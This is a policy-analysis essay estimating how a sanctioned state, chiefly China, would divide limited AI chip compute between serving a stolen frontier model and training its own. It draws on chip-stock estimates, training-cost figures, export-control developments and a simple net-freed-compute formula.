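# How a sanctioned state would divide scarce AI chips between running stolen models and training its own

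## What is being divided, and how could a stolen model change the division?

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the most powerful of these chips, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022. A state under such export controls has a limited compute stock, meaning the AI chips its developers and agencies can use at a given time, at home or rented abroad. It has to split that stock between making new models and running the ones it has.

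Suppose a sanctioned state's spies steal a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best in the world at the time, from an American company. The theft could free chips for training, because the state can skip work that the victim has already done. It could instead draw chips into serving, because people want to use a better model and every use takes chip time. This matters most for China, because it has a sizeable stock of chips and companies that train their own models. A small sanctioned state with few chips and no serious training programme has much less to reallocate.

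### What the thief gets, and what it would run on

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these billions of values until they represent what the model knows, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. RAND, an American policy research organisation, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the file, the software to run it and enough suitable chips can use the model without asking its maker. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so only closed models, such as the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, are worth stealing. Customers use those models by sending questions to the company's computers, which return answers without releasing the weights.

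Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The token is a useful unit of work because a model must do some calculation for every token it processes, both in training and when answering someone.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by having it imitate very good solutions to problems, or by giving it hard problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A model that is stronger after pre-training gains more from post-training, and developers can use what it learns there to improve the next round of pre-training.

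Serving means running a finished model for users outside the research programme, such as the public, paying companies or a ministry. The chip time it needs depends on how many people use the model and how long the model works on each request. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, made this point in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024. If a model that used to answer in one second now reasons for ten, nobody else can use those chips for ten seconds.

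Heim also thought that people expected export controls to work too quickly. Controls reduce the quality and number of a country's chips over time, but they do not stop it from training an advanced model the day they take effect. The first version, in 2022, had thresholds loose enough that Nvidia could design a chip for China that was about as good as the banned ones, and Washington took a year to close the gap. The United States now has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. At the time of the interview, Heim thought that a Chinese developer could probably still find enough chips to train a competitive system. He was less sure that China could serve such a system to a large population, and that doubt supports the second of the two rival answers.

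### Why the unit is the chip-hour

Work does not use up a chip, at least not on the timescale of a monthly plan. What runs out is its time. So the thing that a state divides is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. (Where the chips are of different makes, analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power.)

A hypothetical state with 100,000 identical chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it moves a tenth of its chips from training to serving for that month, training permanently loses 7.2 million chip-hours, but the state can move the chips back the next month. The state therefore has to schedule time on its chips, but it doesn't use them up as it would fuel.

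The state can try one split of its chips and later change it, so a wrong decision after a theft does less harm than it might seem. But users who rely on a model will complain if it disappears, and a large training run needs many chips together for weeks, so scattered spare hours are of little use to it. Smaller jobs can use those hours. Heim told ChinaTalk that the leading AI companies have a constant internal competition for compute, in which more for research means less for deployment, and he wondered whether they run experiments at night, when fewer people are using ChatGPT. He had no load data and offered this only as a guess. If developers do work this way, chips set aside for daytime users are still available for research at night, and a simple count of "serving chips" overstates how much compute serving takes away from research.

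### Four uses of the same stock

Dividing chip use into training and running models is too coarse for this question, because a good deal of the running happens as part of research. Four categories cover the relevant uses.

The first use of compute is serving, described above. The second is the final training run, which produces the model that the developer releases. The third is experiments, which cover everything before that run: small trial models, tests of new ideas, and failed attempts. Heim thinks that many of the breakthroughs that make models cheaper to train come from large experimental programmes like this, so a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and learns less.

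The fourth use, research inference, means running a model within the research programme. CNAS gives the examples of developers prompting their own models to write synthetic data for training the next generation, using models to filter errors and duplicates out of training data, and using one model to grade another's work. The quality of the grader matters a lot. Almost any model can check a simple sum, but it takes a very capable one to judge whether a program translated into another programming language still does everything the original did.

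Research inference and serving can be the same computation on the same chip. An intelligence agency that has a model summarise a million documents is serving it, while a laboratory that has the same model write a million worked solutions to train its successor is doing research inference. The only workable rule is to sort by purpose, and even then some cases remain unclear. Heim expected the distinction between training and deployment to become less clear, and cited AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned by playing against itself, in which the two happened at once. Answers that a model generates as part of its own final training run count as part of that run.

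Serving models to users can also help research. Heim described a loop in which fewer users mean less training data and less revenue, and less revenue means fewer chips for the next round of training. The data effect applies to any developer, but the revenue effect seems weaker for a sanctioned state, because sanctions are meant to make it hard to buy more chips even with more money.

### Counting what a theft frees

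The quantity of interest is net freed compute, which is the compute the theft saves the state on training and experiments minus the compute it adds for serving. We can express it with three fractions and a total.

- C is the number of chip-hours that the compute stock yields in some period, say a month.
- s, the serving share, is the fraction of the stock that went to serving before the theft.
- f, the avoided share, is the fraction of the state's own research and training compute that the theft makes unnecessary.
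- m, the serving multiplier, is the serving load after the theft divided by the load before it.

Before the theft, serving takes sC chip-hours and research and training take the other (1 − s)C. The theft saves a fraction f of the latter and raises the former from sC to msC. So:

net freed compute = f(1 − s)C − (m − 1)sC

A stolen model could save chip time overall or use more of it, depending on how much serving grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state has 100 million chip-hours a month and uses 40 million for serving and 60 million for research and training. If the theft makes a quarter of the research and training unnecessary, it saves 15 million chip-hours. If serving then grows by a fifth, that uses 8 million, for a net gain of 7 million. If serving grows by half, that uses 20 million, for a net loss of 5 million, which has to come out of research and training.

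The baseline in this calculation is a state that already serves its own models, so only the increase in serving counts as an effect of the theft. A stolen frontier model might occupy a huge number of chips, but many of those chips were already serving users. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users, by 80,000 Hours' figures. If ByteDance switched that chatbot to a stolen model, and the same people asked the same questions and each answer took the same amount of computation, m would be exactly 1 and the added serving would be zero. Serving could increase because new users arrive, existing users bring longer tasks, or the stolen model needs more computation per token. It could also decrease if the stolen model is more efficient than the one it replaces.

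If a state served no models before the theft, s is zero and the multiplier has no meaning. The whole serving load is new, so one has to subtract it directly.

The first term, the avoided share, is a share of the chip-hours the state was already devoting to research and training. Theft cannot free more chip-hours than that, however large the model's embodied compute. The embodied compute is what the original developer used to make the model, and it may be far more than the state could ever have supplied.

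The second term excludes research inference with the stolen model. If the state uses the model to write training data, it has chosen how to use its research compute and has lost none of it to users outside the programme. A negative total does not mean that the theft was a mistake, because the state now has a better model in use, which may well have been what it wanted.

Training a system may take tens of thousands of chips, Heim said in ChinaTalk, but the result is "just a file", and whoever gets hold of it can "reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs entirely" (GPUs are the usual kind of AI chip). That is right about acquiring a model, but running a stolen model still takes chips. Heim acknowledges this constraint elsewhere in the conversation, when he says that a country short of compute might be able to deploy a model to 1 million users when it would have liked to reach 10 million.

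### Has any state stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of late November 2026, there is no public confirmation that any state has stolen an AI model, so how a state would divide its chips after such a theft is still hypothetical.

When American officials and legislators speak of stolen models, they usually mean distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, rather than theft of the weights. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in April 2026, is about this kind of extraction. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap with America, referring to outputs harvested through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The most specific accusation is in NSA, CISA and FBI's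 *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and judges that the Chinese government was likely aware, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The firms are accused of extracting billions of tokens, which would not give them a copy of the weights.

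When a developer distils an American model, the American company's chips produce the answers, which, as CNAS points out, frees the developer's own compute for other uses. But a developer with stolen weights has to produce every answer on its own chips.

None of the thefts and intrusions on record is known to have reached the weights of a frontier model. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee in January 2026. He had been charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, and his case is the closest thing to a proven theft for a state. The same story covers a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI in which an outsider took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker got only into chat channels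 open to the whole company.

Private security firms carried out two of the 2026 break-ins. In July, researchers at Hacktron AI got into OpenAI employees' accounts and from there into its main code repository, which OpenAI says does not hold model weights. In October, a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic within 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software. Anthropic confirmed the breach, and TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported that the agents had not reached source code or weights.

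A foreign government may have been connected to another case, though this is unproven. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

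These assurances all come from the companies that were breached, which have reason to want them to be true and might not know if they were false. A state that had committed such a theft would keep quiet about it, and the joint House report has a classified annex. The lack of a public case is therefore only modest evidence that no theft has happened. The incidents do suggest that determined outsiders can get worryingly far into these companies.

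In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to request data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters report on the letters, notes that few cases of hostile actors stealing weights are known. The companies and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to her. Khanna's request suggests that there is no public case to study. Without one, nobody can observe f or m directly, so any estimate has to come from what developers spend on their own models and what they have done with models they obtained legally.

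## How many chips does a sanctioned state have, and can each do either job?

The formula for net freed compute assumes that the state's total chip-hours are known and that every chip-hour is equally good for training and serving. Both assumptions are doubtful for China. Estimates of its chip stock vary by more than a factor of two, and much of the stock is chips that developers rarely use for big training runs.

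### Counting China's chips

The most detailed public count is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, where the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. He estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The world's chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. China's share is therefore roughly 14%.

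| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Legal imports are the best documented, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings give a good idea of what they sold to China. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s, the last chip Nvidia designed to fit within American export limits, before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. Most of the domestic chips are from Huawei's Ascend line, and Zakaria could check those numbers against company reports. He did not subtract chips that have since burned out.

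Zakaria estimated the number of smuggled and rented chips with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain input, repeat this many thousands of times, and base the estimate on the spread of results. A single piece of news can change such an estimate a lot. His median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

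Epoch AI's own smuggling estimate is higher. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, she collected allegations of diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect perhaps a quarter of diverted chips. On the Chinese side, she multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one handles. The combined median was 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Replacing Zakaria's smuggling figure with hers brings his total for China's stock to about 3 million.

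In a companion ChinaTalk article with the same title, Nick Corvino started from workloads instead of chips. He estimated that China's AI services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running all the time. Since a serving chip is busy only about 55% of the time, that implies 431,000 installed chips, and he added 128,000 for training, for a minimum of roughly 560,000. To estimate the whole stock, he assumed that a fifth of the chips China has ever acquired are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, being installed or waiting between jobs. This again gave 2.8 million. The agreement is only weak support for that total, because the one-fifth is a rough figure drawn from conversations and common estimates, and a plausible range of 10% to 30% gives anything from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

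Corvino estimates that serving occupies about 77% of the chips in use, which would be a rough first value for the serving share, s. But his serving total includes systems that rank videos on Douyin and systems that analyse surveillance footage, neither of which a stolen language model would replace. He extrapolates his training total from DeepSeek V3, a model from late 2024, so that total may well be too low for 2026.

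### Why published shares range from 5% to 14%

Some analysts put China's share of world compute at 11 or 12% and others at 5%, mostly because they measure it differently. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch's data on AI chip ownership, gives China 11.5% in gigawatts of power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. Chinese chips do less computing per watt, so measuring by power overstates China's share of computing capacity.

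The 5% figure also seems to omit some chips. Five per cent of 20 million is 1 million, but Juniewicz's report implies that China's legal imports and domestic production total about 1.2 million. The 5% figure therefore probably excludes most of the chips China smuggled and all those it rents. The 16-to-1 American lead that 80,000 Hours gives fits this narrower count. On Zakaria's figures, the rest of the world has about six times as much as China.

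The wider count is the better starting point for a state deciding what to do with a stolen model, because the state can use smuggled and rented chips too. But more than a third of the chips in that count are rented, and rented chips have their own problem.

### How much could the stock grow in a year?

A planner scheduling next month's work can treat the stock as fixed. Over a year that assumption fails, at least for China. (Russia, Iran and North Korea have no chipmaker comparable to Huawei, so they would have to buy, smuggle or rent.)

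Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which would equal about 23 million H100s. *2028* (2026), a policy essay by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those percentages very probably come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), which gives the same ones.

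Anthropic uses these numbers to argue for tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check them, but they don't seem to be slanted against Huawei. The Council assumed Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it called very aggressive assumptions, and Epoch reached nearly the same share for 2026 from its own model of Huawei's memory supply. Estimates of Huawei's past output differ much more. Epoch thinks Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP says American officials expected no more than about 200,000 advanced ones.

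Zakaria counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China, and another 880,000 from Huawei would increase that by almost half in a single year. This comparison is more useful for understanding how China divides its chips than a comparison with Nvidia, which shows how far China is behind the United States.

Huawei may struggle to sustain this output. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories make very little of it. Epoch estimates that 430,000 of the 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and it expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only 240,000 use Chinese-made memory. If Huawei had to rely on domestic memory alone, its output would reach around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, not much more than it will make in 2026.

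Legal imports could add chips faster than Huawei can, but only if both the US and Chinese governments allow it. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. According to the House committee's report, Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and press reports suggested that more than 400,000 chips could arrive. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so that many would add over a fifth to the stock inside China, and all of them would be suitable for training. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) cites a reported licence cap of 75,000 chips per customer, which would limit those three companies to 225,000.

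In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* described the H200 shipments as stalled in regulatory limbo. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese market for AI accelerators at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. So it would be a mistake to add 400,000 H200s to China's stock just because they were approved.

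Juniewicz estimates that smuggling grew quickly too, from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Arrests may have slowed it since. Trade statistics suggest that large flows can go unnoticed for some time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

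Renting is probably the quickest way to add capacity, since somebody else has already bought the chips and built the data centre. It is also legal, because American export controls cover the shipment of a chip but not its use over the internet. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, can still rent them without any cap. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of Tencent, which signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents in total. Her upper limit is everything on the market that American AI companies have not already taken, and she thinks the true figure is likely to be near the bottom of the range.

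Growth of this kind makes it easier for the state to choose between serving a stolen model and training its own, because new chips can cover some new demand for serving. But a new H200 used to answer users' questions could have been used for training instead.

### Would a thief put a stolen model on rented chips?

Running a stolen model on a rented chip requires copying the weights onto another company's computer. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, though they technically can. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the US government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Tan thinks this is the most likely reason Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries such as Malaysia, even though American law would let them rent in the United States.

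A company that rents chips to train its own model takes a modest risk, since it loses only some privacy if American intelligence learns what it is doing. A state that wants to hide its theft of a model risks more, because running the model on rented chips would expose evidence of the theft.

It could also lose access to the chips. Tan says Washington could quickly restrict cloud access if China's AI became more threatening, and a confirmed theft of frontier weights would be an obvious reason to do so. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give the Commerce Department the power to impose such restrictions, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

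So the stock that China could safely use for a stolen model is closer to 1.8 million H100-equivalents than to 2.8 million. It could get around part of this limit by moving its own models to rented chips abroad and using the freed chips at home for the stolen one. Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Such reports seem more convincing than Zakaria's doubt that rented chips could do large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay is a serious problem only between chips working on the same run, and those can sit together in one building in Malaysia.

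The swap would not work for further training of the stolen model, which requires the model's weights and so would have to stay at home. If Washington responded to the theft by ending the rentals, China would lose over a third of its stock, including many of its newest chips, just when it had an extra model to run.

### Why training is harder on chips than serving

A large training run uses all its chips on a single calculation. In each step, every chip does its part, exchanges results with the others and waits for them all to finish before starting the next. Slow connections between chips therefore leave them idle. A single failed chip can stop the whole run until engineers work around it and restart from the last saved copy.

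Huawei's chips are at a disadvantage on all of this. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei's custom network for linking 384 chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and it plans a system of 8,192 for the end of 2026. But at that size, distant chips have to share parts of the network, so performance depends on how well the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

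The software is also a weak point. Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, have been used and debugged for well over fifteen years. Developers often complain that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is poorly documented and crashes. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia.

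Smuggled Nvidia chips avoid the software problem, but they are harder to maintain because Nvidia will not service them. Zakaria thinks it is unclear how many are usable in large clusters.

Serving tolerates slow or broken chips better than training does because its jobs are largely independent. Each running copy of a large model may need a group of chips, but one copy doesn't have to wait for another. If a chip is slow, only that copy's users get slower answers, and if it breaks, the operator can send their requests to another copy.

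Some chips that are poor for training are good for serving models to users. The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, but Nvidia gave it plenty of memory bandwidth, and a lack of bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate text. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic power, so China's 1.5 million H20s count as about 224,000, which understates how many users China could serve.

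Huawei has specialised even further. Half of the chips Epoch expects it to make in 2026 are 950PRs, which use cheaper, slower memory and are designed for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's request before generating a response. A state would want to pair them with other chips that are better at generating the response.

### What Chinese developers use domestic chips for

Few companies publish how they divide their chips, so Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, read job postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its main system for running language models using Nvidia's CUDA, which means it still serves users on Nvidia chips. Another ByteDance posting favoured people with experience of Ascend and of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, for both training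 and inference (running a finished model).

Their "best guess" was that Chinese developers use domestic chips quite often for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. They call it a guess because a job posting shows which skills a company wants, not how many chips it uses. Other evidence supports the guess. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. They also note that ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

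However, Wu and colleagues think developers do use domestic chips to post-train large models and to train small ones. Z.ai trained an image generator called GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips, but it has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than those developers' largest models. The speech-technology company iFLYTEK reportedly trained a language model entirely on domestic hardware as early as January 2024. Huawei has also trained language models on its own chips, though its published runs used only several thousand of them.

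The distinction between the two kinds of chip may also be weakening. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs as well as inference for popular models. If DeepSeek or Alibaba pre-trained a flagship model on Ascend chips, much of the distinction would disappear.

For now, a good Nvidia chip can either train or serve models, but most domestic chips can serve them and are a poor choice for a large pre-training run.

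### When extra serving costs training nothing

Suppose a state has 100 units of compute, of which 60 can train or serve models and 40 can only serve them. If users need 40 units, the weaker chips can meet all of that demand, leaving all 60 of the other units for training. If users need 55, serving also takes 15 of those 60 units, a quarter of the state's training capacity.

The formula from the previous section doesn't account for weaker chips that can serve models but not train them. It overstates the loss to training if those chips had spare capacity before the theft. Suppose serving grows from 30 units to 40 after a theft, and the weaker chips handle all of the growth. The formula subtracts 10 units from whatever the theft saved, but training loses nothing because those units could never have been used for it. If serving instead grows from 40 units to 55 and the weaker chips were already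 full at 40, the formula correctly subtracts 15.

The 60 and 40 are invented, but they are close to China's position. In Zakaria's count, domestic chips, H20s and a similar AMD chip come to about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or 40% of the stock. Without the rented chips, the share rises to 63%. This mix would suit a state with a stolen model, because China could run stolen weights most safely on the chips inside the country, and most of those are poorly suited to large training runs anyway. It could keep training its own models on the rented Nvidia chips, which are too exposed for the stolen one.

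I would not treat that 40% as free, however.

Developers also use domestic chips for post-training, small trial models and probably research inference, so a surge of users could crowd out research without using any of the chips reserved for the final training run. The 40% figure also depends on a frontier model built for American hardware running tolerably well on Huawei's, and engineers would have to adapt the software to test that.

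## How much training compute does a stolen model save?

The case for a large saving comes from Lennart Heim, who argues that anyone who obtains a model's weights doesn't need the chips that trained it. He told ChinaTalk that leaks of the companies' secrets completely undermine American export controls.

Stealing a model could give a state a capability it lacks the chips to build, but the theft frees only the compute that the state would otherwise have spent on training. This avoided compute may be far less than the model's embodied compute, which is the compute used to train it. A state that would not have trained a model of its own saves no training compute by stealing one.

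### How far apart the two quantities are

Analysts measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. According to Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*, OpenAI said it had used over 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas but did not name the type. Nvidia's chief executive then said they were Grace Blackwells.

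Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost of the run at $500 million to $1 billion and its length at 90 to 120 days. With 100,000 GPUs, that is 216 million to 288 million GPU-hours. A Blackwell does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per hour as an H100, so the run took roughly 540 million to 720 million H100-equivalent hours. If the chips ran at 35% to 40% of their top speed, the run used between 7 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

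Other estimates for American training runs are similar. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months. The largest run that Epoch AI lists as known, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The pre-training run for V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about a hundred times smaller. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (its active parameters), and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The run therefore took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion).

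Suppose DeepSeek had been about to start that run, but got hold of Astra's weights and cancelled the run. It would have a model that took close to 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and it would have freed about a hundredth of that compute.

China might have managed a run like Astra's on its own chips. OpenAI's 100,000 Blackwells equal about 250,000 H100s. By Zakaria's count, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, of which perhaps 670,000 suit large training runs. An Astra-sized run would have tied up more than a third of those for three or four months, if anyone could have gathered them from their many owners. That would be a drastic step for a country whose whole domestic stock is about the size of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But if Beijing had been planning such a run, the theft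 would save all the compute it required.

A small state with 5,000 H100s has 3.6 million chip-hours a month and would need more than 12 years to do what OpenAI did in four months. Stealing Astra would give it a model it could not have trained in any useful time, but the theft would free no chips if the state had no training programme.

The training compute embodied in a stolen model is also a poor guide to the model's value. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more training compute than its successor, GPT-5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

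### What developers spend on final runs

Estimating the avoided share, f, requires knowing how much of a developer's research compute goes to the final training run, the part a finished model most obviously replaces. Companies rarely publish this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculated this share for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on research compute.

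MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. To find out how much of this went to final runs, Denain and Wu looked at the models each company released in a year-long window that began one quarter later, because developers pay for the compute some months before a release. They took the training FLOP of each model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars:

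cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves, and it is well below 1 because chips wait for data and for each other. For pre-training on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for China after the first export controls, Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 50,000 draws. V4-Pro isn't in their sample, but under the same assumptions its pre-training would take 8 million to 18 million chip-hours and cost $11 million to $53 million.

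Final training runs made up 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Epoch had earlier estimated that they made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released.

Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the total but could not remove the experiments behind them. For a theft, though, 12.2% is arguably the better number, because a stolen language model doesn't replace a video generator and f is a share of all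 research compute, including video.

Z.ai's share could be too high, since its disclosure covers the computing services it buys but not the hardware it owns. It could also be too low, because the final runs cost more if utilisation is lower. Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts, at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

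They also warn that they measured spending rather than operations. Chips used for experiments sit idle more often than chips in a final run, either between jobs or after a crash, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. This matters less for a state dividing up its chips, because a chip reserved by one research team is unavailable to others even when idle, and spending tracks reserved hours fairly well.

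A bigger worry is that the shares may have changed since. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, OpenAI's research compute spending was set to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. In a year like that, cancelling the final run would save an unusually small share of that spending.

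### A range for the avoided share

With these figures the avoided share can be split into parts:

f = ar + e(1 − r) − d

- r is the share of research and training compute that goes to final runs.
- a is the fraction of those final runs that the state cancels.
- e is the fraction of its other research compute that it no longer needs.
- d is the compute it spends on adapting the stolen model, again as a share of research and training compute.

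We assume for now that d is zero. If the theft replaces every final run but nothing else, a is 1, e is 0, and f equals r. If the theft also makes half of the other research unnecessary, e is 0.5.

| Developer | Final runs as a share of research compute (r) | f if only final runs go | f if half the other research goes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
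| MiniMax | 22.6% | 0.23 | 0.61 |

Z.ai's row gives a reasonable working range of about 0.12 to 0.56. Corvino estimated that China uses about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training. If that were the whole research and training pool, a stolen model would free about 15,000 of them at the low end of the range and about 72,000 at the high end.

The low end of the range comes from company accounts, but the high end depends almost entirely on the assumption that e is one half, and nobody has measured e. This is why the high end is nearly the same for all three companies, although MiniMax's r is more than twice OpenAI's. At Z.ai's value of r, each extra tenth of the other research that the state can drop adds about 0.09 to f, so the size of the saving depends mostly on what the experiments were for.

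These are also figures for single companies. If only one developer, with a tenth of the country's research compute, gets the stolen file, the national f is a tenth of that developer's.

### Which experiments the weights make unnecessary

A thief can learn a lot about a model from its weights and the configuration files that usually accompany them. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so V4-Pro shows what a thief would and wouldn't learn. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* takes the model's vocabulary size, the length of text it can handle and the number formats of its weights from the configuration file. It relies on DeepSeek's own documentation for the amount of training data and the method used to adjust the weights during training. A thief wouldn't have that kind of documentation unless he stole it too.

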